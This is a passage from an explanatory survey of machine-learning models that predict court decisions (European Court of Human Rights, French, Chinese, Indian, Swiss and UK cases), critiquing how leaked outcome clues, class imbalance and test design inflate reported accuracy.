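Even the tests on later years used facts taken from finished judgments, so they were not forecasts. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling argued that this was acceptable because the Court lists the facts years earlier, in the communicated case. But the communicated case is a separate document. Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues later built a website, described in *JURI SAYS*, that uses communicated cases to forecast judgments.

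### Predicting from judges' surnames

In another experiment, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling gave the SVM only the surnames of the judges who heard each case. Each case became a list of 185 yes-or-no values, one for each judge. The average accuracy was 65%, only ten points lower than with the text. The researchers concluded that the judges on the panel influence the decision "to a large extent".

I don't think the experiment shows this. The judge from the accused state always sits on the panel, so the surnames often reveal which country the complaint is against, and some countries lose much more often than others. Judges also serve limited terms, so the names reveal roughly when the Court decided the case. A model could use this information even if every judge would have voted the same way. This model also used only the panel's decision, while the Supreme Court models used each justice's own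 votes. To separate the judges' influence from the effects of country and date, a researcher would have to compare different panels hearing similar complaints against the same country in the same period.

Place names also affected the text models. "Chechen Republic" was among the phrases most strongly associated with a violation of the right to life, while "Bosnia and Herzegovina" was associated with no violation. Such a link may help to predict the outcome of a case from Chechnya, but it does not show whether the authorities in that case did anything wrong.

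### Why 80% can be worse than always answering "violation"

Both research teams balanced violations and non-violations in their data, but most of the Court's judgments find a violation. The European Court of Human Rights' *Overview 1959-2016* (2017) reports at least one violation in 84% of all judgments since 1959. For 2025, the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (2026) gives 816 out of 914 judgments, or 89%. These figures count a violation of any article, so the share for a single article can be lower. In the data that Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling downloaded, it was 71% for Article 3 and 87% for Article 6.

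Their Article 6 model recognised 76% of the violations and 87% of the non-violations, which made it right in 81% of the balanced cases. If it did equally well on 1,000 cases in the Court's actual proportions, the results would be:

| | Actual violations | Actual non-violations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted violation | 656 | 18 |
| Predicted no violation | 212 | 114 |

The model's accuracy falls to 77%, while always answering "violation" would be right 87% of the time. The largest drop is in its "no violation" predictions, which were right 78% of the time in the balanced test but would be right only 35% of the time here. Violations are so common that even a modest error rate among them produces more false "no violation" predictions than there are actual non-violations.

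Balancing is still useful because without it, a program may learn only that violations are common, and the researcher can't easily tell whether it has learned anything from the text. This model clearly had learned from the text, since 97% of its predictions of "violation" would be right in the table above, compared with 87% for always answering "violation". Someone using it on real cases could also require stronger evidence before predicting "no violation". But its balanced accuracy can't be compared directly with the scores for the US Supreme Court, where the researchers kept the natural proportions of outcomes.

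### The French Court of Cassation

*Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases* (Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues, 2017) reported much higher scores on 126,865 rulings of the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. Its linear SVM classified rulings into six outcomes, mainly *rejet* (the court rejects the appeal) and *cassation* (it quashes the lower court's decision), with 96.9% accuracy. Accuracy was 92.8% when the outcomes were split into eight more narrowly defined categories.

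The researchers compared these scores with random guessing in proportion to how common each outcome was, which would be right in 48% and 41% of cases. Always answering *rejet* would be right more often, in about 54% and 55% of cases, but the SVM still beat it easily. In a second study, *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain* (2017), Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues raised the scores to 98.6% and 96.2% by averaging the probabilities from several SVMs.

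The documents were complete rulings, so the researchers had to hide the outcome. They first deleted the words in the labels. Verb forms such as *casse* ("quashes") were still among the twenty most useful remaining words, so they deleted those forms too. They hoped the result would resemble a lawyer's draft description of a case.

Deleting words such as *casse* ("quashes") probably didn't remove every clue to the ruling. When Şulea and colleagues examined the most useful phrases of two and three words, they found fragments such as *la cause*, *le pourvoi* ("the appeal") and *et pour être* rather than facts about the disputes. They concluded that these fragments belonged to formulas typical of particular rulings. When the Court of Cassation quashes a decision, it traditionally returns *la cause et les parties* (the case and the parties) to their earlier position and sends them to another court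 *pour être fait droit* (for a decision), and most of that wording remains after *casse* is deleted.

Şulea and colleagues deleted every digit from the same texts and could still assign 87% of the rulings to the correct one of seven periods, most of them a decade long. Their tests of outcome prediction mixed rulings from all the periods, so the program could learn how the court phrased its rulings in each period and apply this to other rulings from the same period.

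Şulea and colleagues suggested that the scores were high partly because French judges have less freedom to interpret the law. That may be true, but the leftover formulas are a simpler explanation. Medvedeva and McBride cite the French result among those that make predicting court decisions look like a solved problem. A lawyer preparing an appeal could not expect similar accuracy, because the court would not yet have written the sentences the program relied on.

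## Neural networks and large case collections, 2017 to 2023

A classifier that counts words treats each word as unrelated to every other. Chinese judgments normally use the formal word 殴打 ("hit") and seldom 暴打 ("beat up"), so a support vector machine (SVM) trained on them learns almost nothing about the second word. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Predict Charges for Criminal Cases with Legal Basis*, use this example to explain why an SVM does badly on news reports of crimes. They built a neural network, which can use the similarity between the two words. A neural network has far more weights to adjust than an SVM and so needs more cases, but China had been publishing its courts' judgments online since 2013, and soon there were millions.

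### Embeddings and attention

An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, often one or two hundred numbers long. A program computes these numbers from a large body of text and gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. "Hit" and "beat up" both tend to occur near "victim" and "bruises", so their embeddings are similar, and much of what a network learns about one carries over to the other.

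Luo and colleagues used a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a new list of numbers for each word that also reflects its neighbours. The network must then combine these lists into a single one for the whole case. A plain average would give "on the morning of" as much influence as "knife". Attention is a weighted average in which the network learns how much weight to give each item. It first calculates a score for each item and then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

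weight = e^score / (sum of e^score over all items)

In one of the judgments that Luo and colleagues collected, the owner of a farm vehicle caught a man trying to steal its battery. The man wounded the owner with a knife while escaping, and the court convicted him of robbery. The scores below are invented.

| Part of the facts | Score | e^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the owner's door before dawn with tools | 0 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
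| Tried to steal the battery | 1 | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| Wounded the owner with a knife while escaping | 2 | 7.4 | 0.67 |

Two-thirds of the combined list comes from the part about the knife, which is what makes this case a robbery and not a theft.

### Looking up the law before predicting the charge

Chinese judgments cite the articles of the Criminal Law on which they rely. Luo and colleagues wanted their program to find these articles too, partly so that users could see a legal basis for its answer. They trained it on 50,000 judgments and tested it on another 5,000, all with a single defendant. There were 50 charges, and the researchers hid any charge names that appeared in the facts. The program works as follows:

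1. A separate SVM for each of 321 articles estimates how relevant that article is to the facts. The program keeps the top 20.
2. The network turns the facts into one list of numbers, using attention first over words and then over sentences.
3. It does the same for the 20 articles, except that the facts of the case determine which words and articles get the most weight.
4. It joins the two lists, calculates a probability for each charge, and predicts every charge with a probability above 40%.

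The top 20 included 94% of the articles the courts had cited. But the courts cited fewer than four per case on average, so most of the 20 were irrelevant and the network had to learn to give them little weight.

Luo and colleagues reported both macro-F1 and micro-F1. Micro-F1 pools all the predictions before calculating precision and recall, so common charges dominate it.

| Model and input | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
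|---|---|---|
| SVM, facts only | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Network, facts only | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Network, facts and the 20 retrieved articles | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Network, facts and the articles the court cited | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the SVM with a network, and the gains were largest for the rarer charges. Retrieving the articles added only about a point. The last row is an upper limit that no forecaster could reach, because the judge chooses the articles as part of the decision, and an article that defines theft practically reveals the charge.

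The articles helped more in a small test on 100 news reports, which three law students had labelled with suitable charges. The SVM's micro-F1 fell to 0.57. The network scored 0.71 with the facts alone and 0.79 with the articles. This test is closer to the intended use, in which members of the public describe a case in their own words, but its labels did not come from a court.

### CAIL2018

In *CAIL2018*, Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) released 2,676,075 Chinese criminal cases, far more than any earlier collection for predicting judgments. The labels cover 183 articles of law, 202 charges and the prison terms. They extracted the labels automatically, which was possible because Chinese judgments follow a standard format. They left out cases with several defendants and rare charges, such as insulting the national flag, that had fewer than 30 cases.

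Even so, the ten most common charges cover 79% of the cases and the ten rarest cover 0.12%. A model that never predicts any of the ten rarest loses at most 0.12 percentage points of accuracy. In a macro-average, which weights every charge equally, those ten make up 5% of the score. In the first tests by Xiao and colleagues, a neural network had the highest accuracy on charges, 97.6%, but it missed most of the rare crimes, and its average recall per charge was only 21%. An SVM had a lower accuracy, 94.0%, but an average recall of 56%.

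Several hundred teams entered the competition based on this collection. After they submitted their final models, the organisers gathered 35,922 new judgments to test them on. The teams therefore could not have tuned their models to the test cases, though the facts still came from finished judgments. According to *Overview of CAIL2018*, the best team reached a micro-F1 of 0.96 and a macro-F1 of 0.84 on charges. Teams improved their results on rare charges with methods such as repeating cases with those charges in the training data or combining several models.

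Prison terms were harder, and the scoring was lenient. A prediction earned between 0 and 1 point depending on the difference between two logarithms:

d = |log(actual months + 1) − log(predicted months + 1)|

A prediction earned full marks if d was at most 0.2 and no marks if d was above 1. With natural logarithms, any prediction from 10 to 14 months gets full marks for a one-year sentence, as does any from 99 to 146 months for a ten-year sentence. The best team averaged 77.7 out of 100, but this is not the percentage of sentences it predicted correctly. Many teams also improved their results greatly by adding hand-chosen features, such as the defendant's age and the amount of money involved. These features are much like the coded facts that neural networks were supposed to make unnecessary.

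### A theft case in three steps

A judge in a Chinese criminal case decides first which article applies, then the charge, then the sentence. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning*, built a model called TopJudge that makes its predictions in the same order. They illustrate the judge's reasoning with a theft. Early on 24 July 2017, the defendant stole 8,500 yuan in cash and clothes worth 574.20 yuan from a shop in Beijing. Article 264 punishes the theft of a "relatively large amount" with up to three years in prison, and the sentence was six months. TopJudge would process the case like this, with invented probabilities:

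1. It converts the words of the facts into embeddings and combines them into a list of 256 numbers.
2. From this list it calculates a probability for each article, say 90% for Article 264 and 5% for Article 263, on robbery.
3. For the charge, it uses the list of facts together with the internal numbers from the article step. These favour theft.
4. For the sentence, it uses the facts and the internal numbers from both earlier steps, and chooses one of eleven ranges of prison terms.

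The model passes its internal numbers to the next steps, not just the winning article, so any uncertainty between theft and robbery affects those steps too. A mistake about the article can spread in the same way. But the three answers are more likely to be consistent. In one case, a farmer burning a pile of weeds accidentally started a forest fire. A model that predicted all three answers side by side chose the correct article but predicted "arson" with one to two years in prison, although arson under that article carries more than ten. TopJudge correctly predicted that the defendant had caused the fire by negligence, with a sentence of up to six months.

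Zhong and colleagues tested TopJudge on three collections: CJO, from the official website of Chinese judgments; PKU, from a database at Peking University; and CAIL, a small part of CAIL2018. They left out the rarest charges and any case with more than one charge or defendant.

| Collection | Cases | Charge accuracy | Charge macro-F1 | Sentence accuracy | Sentence macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
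| CJO | 1,007,744 | 94.9% | 0.49 | 58.8% | 0.33 |
| PKU | 175,744 | 95.6% | 0.71 | 57.8% | 0.32 |
| CAIL | 113,536 | 85.7% | 0.78 | 38.3% | 0.32 |

The collection with the lowest accuracy on charges has the highest macro-F1, probably because a few common charges dominate it less. The dependency order mattered mostly for rare charges. When the researchers removed the link from article to charge on the PKU cases, accuracy on charges fell by less than a point, but macro-F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.60.

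The links did little for prison terms. On the PKU cases, accuracy was 57.8% both with all the links and with none, though macro-F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.32 with them. In the theft case, this is because knowing that Article 264 applies and that the charge is theft still leaves open every sentence up to three years. Within that range, a court may consider circumstances missing from the description of the facts, such as the defendant being a minor, which usually leads to a lighter sentence. The stolen sum should help, but TopJudge's embeddings cover only words that occur at least 25 times, so the model probably can't use an unusual figure such as 574.20. The most severe sentences are hard to predict for a different reason, which is that there are few cases of life imprisonment or death to learn from.

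Later scores on CAIL2018 may not be comparable, because researchers use different parts of it. *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge* (2024) lists two common versions, one with about 128,000 cases and 119 charges and the other with 1.8 million cases and 130 charges. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) got the best recent result with a language model that searches statutes and precedents before it answers. They tested it and older models on the same 1,000 cases, drawn evenly across the charges, which removes the advantage of knowing the common ones.

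| Model | Charge accuracy | Charge macro-F1 | Sentence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopJudge (2018) | 71.8% | 0.64 | 20.1% |
| BERT | 76.4% | 0.69 | 19.2% |
| LegalEvolver (2026) | 79.4% | 0.72 | 22.1% |

Eight years of work had improved accuracy on charges by about eight percentage points and on sentences by two.

### Judgments that exceed the input limit

BERT, the second model in that table, is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its attention mechanism connects each word directly with every other word in the text, so the numbers that represent a word depend on its context. For example, "sentence" gets different numbers in "a sentence of six months" and "the last sentence of the letter". BERT is also pre-trained, which means that its developers first trained it to fill in missing words in a huge collection of ordinary text. Other researchers can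 then adapt it to a task such as predicting violations, using a few thousand labelled cases.

The drawback is that the number of connections grows with the square of the length of the text. A text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) has about 262,000 pairs of tokens, and a text ten times as long has a hundred times as many. BERT therefore accepts no more than 512 tokens, while judgments often contain several thousand.

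The simplest solution is to cut off everything beyond the limit. A hierarchical transformer instead divides the judgment into chunks that fit, and BERT turns each chunk into one list of numbers. A second, smaller network then combines the lists, with attention or by processing them in order, and predicts the outcome. BERT processes each chunk separately, so the second network can use a contradiction between page 2 and page 9 only if the lists retain the relevant details from both pages. Models with higher limits don't always do better. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) still used 512-token chunks for European human rights cases, because a BERT model trained on legal text classified the cases more accurately than two newer models built for longer inputs.

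### The European Court of Human Rights

*Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) was the first study to use neural networks to predict judgments in English. It used about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, roughly twenty times as many as the 2016 study led by Aletras. The models received the facts of each case and predicted whether the court had found a violation of any article. The researchers trained them on cases up to 2013, half of which had violations, and tested them on 2,998 cases from 2014 to 2018, 66% of which had violations.

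| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Always "violation" | 0.397 |
| SVM with word counts | 0.718 |
| Recurrent network with attention over words, then over facts | 0.805 |
| BERT, first 512 tokens | 0.170 |
| Hierarchical BERT | 0.820 |

Hierarchical BERT scored ten points higher than the SVM, which used word counts, but a recurrent network without any pre-trained transformer also scored nearly nine points higher than the SVM.

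BERT's score with shortened texts is strange, since it is worse than always giving the more common answer. Chalkidis and colleagues blamed the missing text, which may have contributed, but the training also seems to have failed. Average recall was exactly 50% in every run, which is what a model gets if it gives every case the same answer, in this case apparently "no violation". BERT with shortened texts did better than guessing in the Indian experiments described below.

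Predicting which articles the state had violated was much harder. Hierarchical BERT reached a micro-F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the SVM. Of the 66 articles and protocols, 45 never appeared in the training cases, so no model could learn them. For another eleven, with fewer than 50 training cases each, hierarchical BERT scored 0.09. This is the same problem as with the rare charges in China, but with far fewer cases to learn from.

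Like the earlier word-count models, the networks gave weight to place names. In a case of police violence, one put a lot of weight on "concussion" and "bruises" but also on "Kharkiv". When Chalkidis and colleagues replaced all names with labels such as "LOCATION", the macro-F1 of hierarchical BERT fell from 0.820 to 0.801, so names helped a little, but most of its performance came from the rest of the text.

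### The Supreme Court of India

Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021), in *ILDC for CJPE*, collected 34,816 cases that the Supreme Court of India decided between 1947 and April 2020. They labelled a case "accepted" if at least one of its appeals succeeded, and "rejected" otherwise. Indian judgments don't have a uniform structure, so the researchers could not easily separate the facts from the rest. They gave the models the whole text except the final part, which states the decision, and hid the names of judges and parties.

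The test set of 1,517 cases was balanced, so the majority baseline was 50%. The best model was 78% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.78. It split each judgment into chunks of 512 tokens that overlapped by 100, or about eight chunks for an average judgment. XLNet, a transformer similar to BERT, processed the chunks, and a recurrent network combined the results.

Malik and colleagues also tested models that take only one chunk of the judgment, drawn from different parts of the text. BERT's accuracy ranged from 58% to 67% and was highest with the last 512 tokens. The researchers attribute this to the end of the text containing most of the reasons for the decision. The 78% therefore measures outcome classification, not forecasting.

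A law professor's team of five legal experts read 56 of the test cases and predicted the outcomes with 94% accuracy on average, ranging from 89% to 98%. They too could read the court's own reasoning up to the last few lines, so they were not necessarily better forecasters than the American experts of 2002, who scored 59%. Their accuracy does show that the model missed a good deal that was in the text. The experts still misread some judgments, including one in which the court mentioned accepting an earlier appeal while rejecting the present one.

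The experts also marked the sentences they thought explained each decision. To explain the model's predictions, Malik and colleagues hid one chunk at a time and measured how far the probability of the predicted outcome fell. They then scored the sentences in the chunks that mattered in a similar way and kept the top 40%. Hiding chunks near the end caused the largest drops.

How well the two explanations agree depends on the measure. Suppose an expert marks 10 sentences, the model selects 24, and 8 are the same. The model has found 80% of the expert's sentences, but only 31% of the 26 different sentences selected are in both sets. In the actual results, shared text made up 59% to 83% of the smaller selection, depending on the expert, but only about a third of the two combined. The lower figure is more informative because a model can include most of the important sentences just by selecting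 many sentences. Malik and colleagues concluded that the explanations differed widely.

They had also assumed that a BERT model trained on American and European legal texts would not work well in India. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) found that such models improved on these cases after further training on Indian legal texts. *Falkor-IRAC* (May 2026) still called the collection the standard benchmark for Indian legal language processing. In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) used the language model GPT-4o mini and reached an F1 score of 0.80, but only on the 56 cases that the experts had read, where a difference of 0.02 amounts to about one case. Their method searches the text for the present court's own rulings and compares them with what the appellant wanted, so it is even further from a forecast than the 2021 model.

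### The Swiss Federal Supreme Court

For *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer collected 85,268 cases from 2000 to 2020, with 49,882 in German, 31,094 in French and 4,292 in Italian. The model has to predict whether the court approves or dismisses the appeal. They excluded cases with mixed results on the main request and appeals that failed on formal grounds, which removed 40% of the judgments for which they had an outcome.

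Niklaus and colleagues deliberately gave the models only the facts section. The court's legal reasoning would probably have raised the scores, but by the time a judge has written it, most of the work on the case is done and a prediction is of little use. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the court often words the facts to support the result.

About 80% of the German and 81% of the French test cases were dismissals, so always predicting "dismissed" gives high accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 0.45. Hierarchical BERT, which could take up to 2,048 tokens, scored roughly 0.68 to 0.70 in these two languages. It did worse on cases with longer facts, which tend to be more complicated, but its performance did not change noticeably from year to year. *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) used the same cases to test how well models transfer between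 languages, regions and areas of law.

### Why the three scores can't be ranked

All three studies used a hierarchical transformer to choose between two outcomes, so it is tempting to line up their results.

| | European Court of Human Rights | Supreme Court of India | Swiss Federal Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 11,500 | 34,816 | 85,268 |
| Question | Any violation? | Any appeal accepted? | Appeal approved? |
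| Input | Facts | Everything except the ending | Facts |
| Test cases | Later years | Random | Later years |
| Most common outcome in the test | 66% | 50% | 80–81% |
| Macro-F1, majority baseline | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Macro-F1, best model | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.68–0.70 |

The balance of outcomes alone could explain much of the gap between the Swiss score, which looks the worst, and the others. A model that correctly classifies 78% of successful appeals and 78% of unsuccessful ones would have a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the balanced Indian test. In 100 Swiss cases with 80 dismissals, the same model would correctly classify about 62 dismissals and 16 of the 20 approvals, but it would wrongly predict approval in the other 18 dismissals. More than half of its approval predictions would be wrong, and its macro-F1 would fall to 0.72.

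Studies also differ in how they choose test cases. Malik and colleagues defended their random split by arguing that a useful system should work equally well for cases from any period. That aim is reasonable, but a random split can't test whether a model achieves it, because the training set already includes cases from every period. The European and Swiss studies tested their models on cases from later years than the training data.

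The input probably matters most. The Indian model's input included the legal reasoning, while the Swiss model's was limited to the facts. Clerks at Swiss courts estimated that, outside criminal law, the facts take about 10% of the time spent drafting a judgment, the legal reasoning 85% and the ruling 5%.

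## Models that read judgments written after the outcome was known

The Swiss model used only the facts section of each judgment, but the person who finishes that section already knows the outcome. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the European Court's staff draft this section during the proceedings but don't finish it until the judges have decided.

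The outcome can shape how a court writes the facts section, even when everything in it is true. Suppose the police received four calls about a violent husband, ignored two and responded to the other two with warnings. The European Court's judgment will probably dwell on the ignored calls if it finds that the state failed to protect the wife, and on the warnings if it clears the state. A model trained on thousands of such accounts can learn to associate lists of official failures with violations. That association doesn't help the wife's lawyer predict the outcome before the judgment, because the lawyer knows about all four calls but not which ones the court will stress.

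Relying on the court's choice of facts is a form of shortcut learning, in which a model scores well by using a pattern that has little to do with the intended task. Some shortcuts come from leakage, and others come from features such as the place names that earlier models used.

### Counting the real forecasts

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols reviewed 27 papers and, in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, separated forecasting from the two kinds of outcome classification. Medvedeva and McBride later reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023. Only twelve (7%) used data suitable for predicting a future decision, and only seven of those used text. Three more might qualify, but the reviewers couldn't tell because the data are private.

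The twelve papers cover nine courts and report scores between 56% and 79%, while many studies of finished judgments report more than 90%. Only one of the forecasts from text was more than 70% accurate: JURI SAYS, the website on which Medvedeva and colleagues forecast European Court judgments, reached 75%. A later study with fewer documents of the same kind reached 65% to 68%. Two other studies, which used plaintiffs' claims and complaints, reached 67% and 61%.

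These scores mix accuracy with other measures, and the majority baselines differ, so the gap between 70% and 90% does not measure leakage. Suitable data don't guarantee a fair test either. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, whose work on oral argument Medvedeva and McBride discuss, mixed cases from different years in training and testing.

Medvedeva and McBride end with a checklist. Developers should:

1. identify who will use the system
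2. define its purpose and the stage of the case at which that person will use it
3. check that the test set matches the information the user has at that stage
4. decide whether the system needs to explain its predictions, and how
5. consider possible benefits and harms, both to the people involved and to the law

The third item alone rules out most of the 171 papers. It also counts against ADELE, a website where people can enter their own claims in Italian and Bulgarian value-added tax disputes, because its developers never tested it on claims written by users. Another system asks its user about the factors behind a complaint of an unfair trial. Only a judge can settle some of these factors with authority, so the user has to make part of the decision before the program can predict it. SHYSTER had the same problem with "reasonable steps".

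### The same cases before and after judgment

Medvedeva and colleagues compared classification and forecasting directly in 2021. They matched judgments and admissibility decisions of the European Court with the communicated cases, the summaries of complaints that the court sends to governments, often years earlier. They then trained each model twice on the same cases, once on the facts from the final document and once on the communicated cases. The training cases always came from earlier years than the test cases. The macro-F1 scores were:

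| Test year | SVM, final facts | SVM, communicated cases | Hierarchical BERT, final facts | Hierarchical BERT, communicated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

In 2019, hierarchical BERT's score fell from 0.92 to 0.64. It forecast 65% of the cases correctly and the SVM 67%, while always answering "violation" would have been right in 58%. In 2020, always answering "violation" would have been right in 67% of the cases, and all three models the researchers tried did worse.

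Until 2020, hierarchical BERT beat the SVM by 5 to 13 points on the final facts, but the two scored about the same on the communicated cases. Much of the advantage of neural networks in this field may therefore come from processing the court's own account better.

Leakage can't explain the whole drop, however, because a communicated case also contains less information. It gives only the applicant's version of events, while the final facts also include the government's reply. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, similarly notes that JURI SAYS bases its forecasts on only part of what the judges consider.

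Medvedeva and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that the final facts are longer (about 2,000 words on average, compared with 1,800). They cut the middle out of each facts section until it was about as long as the communicated case, and the SVM scored 0.83 for 2019, slightly higher than before. But this controls only for length. To separate leakage from missing information, a researcher would need what both parties had told the court before it decided.

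An American study by Branting and colleagues, described by Medvedeva and colleagues, suggests that early documents can be a poor basis for prediction. The researchers tried to predict whether a bar association would investigate complaints about lawyers. Predictions from the text of the complaints reached a weighted F1 of at most 0.52. The score rose to 0.70 when the association's intake staff had added codes for the type of allegation. The staff added these codes before the decision, so the improvement did not depend on knowing the outcome.

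The scores on the final facts fell sharply for 2020. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the documents' length, vocabulary, format and mix of countries, but could not find a reason.

### Clues in the layout

Santosh and colleagues found another kind of clue in the European cases that Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras published in 2019. Of about 7,000 training cases, 2,600 were complaints that the court declared inadmissible, which the dataset labelled "no violation". In almost all of these, the facts section opens with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In the other training cases, this information is in an earlier section on procedure, which the dataset leaves out, so the paragraph numbers in their facts sections are also higher.

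A model could therefore recognise an inadmissible case by its low paragraph numbers or by the word "represented", without using any information about the dispute. When Santosh and colleagues inserted "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, the models' prediction changed. Deleting the paragraph numbers from the test cases reduced the macro-F1 of their baseline network from 0.81 to 0.51. After they also deleted the numbers from the training cases and retrained the network, it scored 0.83.

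So the network had relied heavily on the numbers but did not need them. This doesn't mean that it then turned to the legal merits, because "represented" was still there, and so was the length of the text, which is usually shorter in inadmissible cases. The researchers tried to remove these clues as well:

1. They trained simple decision trees to predict the outcome from words, recorded the words the trees used, deleted them and repeated the process.
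2. An expert on the court sorted the recorded words into legally relevant ones and distractions.
3. They added a second component to the network, which tried to guess from the network's internal numbers which distracting words were in the text, how long it was and which country the complaint was against.
4. They trained the network to predict the outcome while making the second component fail.

In step 4, the network minimises this quantity:

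error in predicting the outcome − λ × error in guessing the distractions

A larger λ increases the network's reward for hiding the distractions. With all of them included, the macro-F1 was 0.82, about the same as before.

To see what the network used instead, the expert marked the relevant paragraphs in a sample of cases. For each case, the researchers took the same number of paragraphs, choosing those with the most influence on the prediction, and counted how many matched hers. In the test cases, random paragraphs matched 28% of the time, the original network's 30%, and the final network's 34%. The improvement is uncertain because the sample was small and there was only one expert, but a network with a macro-F1 of 0.81 was hardly better than chance at picking out relevant paragraphs.

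Medvedeva and colleagues also counted inadmissible complaints as non-violations, so the same layout clues may have raised their scores on the final facts. The clues might also explain why hierarchical BERT recognised 92% of the non-violations in 2020 but only 38% of the violations. A network would make this kind of mistake if the court had started to mention the applicant's lawyer in every facts section. This explanation is speculative, and Medvedeva and colleagues reported that the format had stayed the same.

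### Giveaway phrases in employment claims

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Joe Watson and colleagues looked for wording that leaks the outcome. They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which often decides several claims in one judgment. The input for each claim was a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words. Language models wrote both from the judgment, and the instructions for the summaries were meant to keep the result out. The outcomes to predict were win, loss and "other", which covers interim results such as an order for more evidence.

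A language model also labelled the training claims, but a human expert read the full judgments to label the 1,128 test claims. Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law predicted the outcomes of the test claims from the same summaries the models used. For 26% of these claims, at least one of the students marked the text as giving away the result.

The best model was a linear classifier that counted three-word phrases, much like the word-count models of 2016. The researchers used the language model DeepSeek to search the classifier's 5,000 phrases for ones that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to", and it flagged 200. They then ran three experiments with these phrases.

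| | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Experts with the same summaries | About 0.51 |
| Model trained on the 200 phrases alone | 0.561 |
| Full model, phrases masked in the test claims | 0.609 |
| Model retrained without the phrases | 0.616 |
| Full model | 0.623 |

Always answering "loss" would score about 0.22. The 200 phrases alone therefore got the model most of the way from there to the full model's score, and they were enough to beat the experts. Yet removing them lowered the score only a little, and even less when the model could learn from the remaining phrases instead. The last three scores are so close that chance could explain much of the difference between them. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when these are available but still find useful signal without them, so researchers should audit judgments for leakage rather than stop using them.

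I think the experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The remaining phrases also come from summaries of judgments, so they still reflect the tribunal's choice of facts. If a tribunal rejects a claim of unfair dismissal and spends much of its account on the employee's absences, the summary will probably mention the absences, which hint at the outcome even without the phrase "claimant failed to".

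The list of phrases was also unreliable. A law professor and a PhD candidate each checked 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which is little better than chance. The 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek left off the list therefore probably include some real giveaways. Phrases also overlap. "The claimant failed to show" contains "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to show", and a model may be able to use any that remain.

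Other errors make leakage look worse than it is. The list included "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages. An employee knows the type of claim when filing it, so if such claims often succeed, a forecast can fairly use that fact. The score of 0.561 therefore isn't due to leakage alone.

The experts' low score is weak evidence that the models understood the claims better, because the instructions allowed the experts only about a minute and a half per claim, and they did not have 32,030 labelled claims to show them how often each type succeeds.

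The experiment shows that the model didn't depend on these phrases. Researchers still don't know whether the remaining signal would help someone before a hearing. A proper test would use the claimant's form and the employer's response, which exist before the hearing, but researchers can rarely get these documents.

### Predicting from lawyers' briefs

Lawyers file their briefs before the judge rules, so knowing the result can't affect what they write. Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *Does Lawyering Matter?*, collected the briefs from 444 employment cases in US federal courts from 2007 to 2018. In each case one side, usually the employer, had asked for summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. The researchers left out requests that judges granted only in part, and judges granted 76% of the rest.

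The precedents that lawyers cited predicted outcomes better than the lawyers' writing style did. For each brief, the program calculated how often other briefs citing the same precedents had won. Predictions based on this measure and three similar ones had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.477. Medvedeva and McBride include this figure, rounded to 0.48, in their list of real forecasts. But always predicting that the side asking for summary judgment will win gives 0.481.

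Tippett and colleagues found it encouraging that a model could do this well without data on which side wrote each brief. However, one of its measures was the success rate of similar briefs from the same side. One side won about three times as often as the other, so this measure is nearly enough to identify the side. When the researchers tested the two sides separately, the coefficient was only 0.18 for briefs requesting summary judgment and 0.19 for briefs opposing it.

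The citations therefore helped a little, but Tippett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the text whether a brief with well-chosen precedents came from a better lawyer or from a lawyer with a better case. Style helped even less. Average sentence length did not predict the outcome, and words such as "clearly" and "obviously", which writing teachers tell lawyers to avoid, were associated slightly more with winning than with losing.

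### Predicting the facts a court will find

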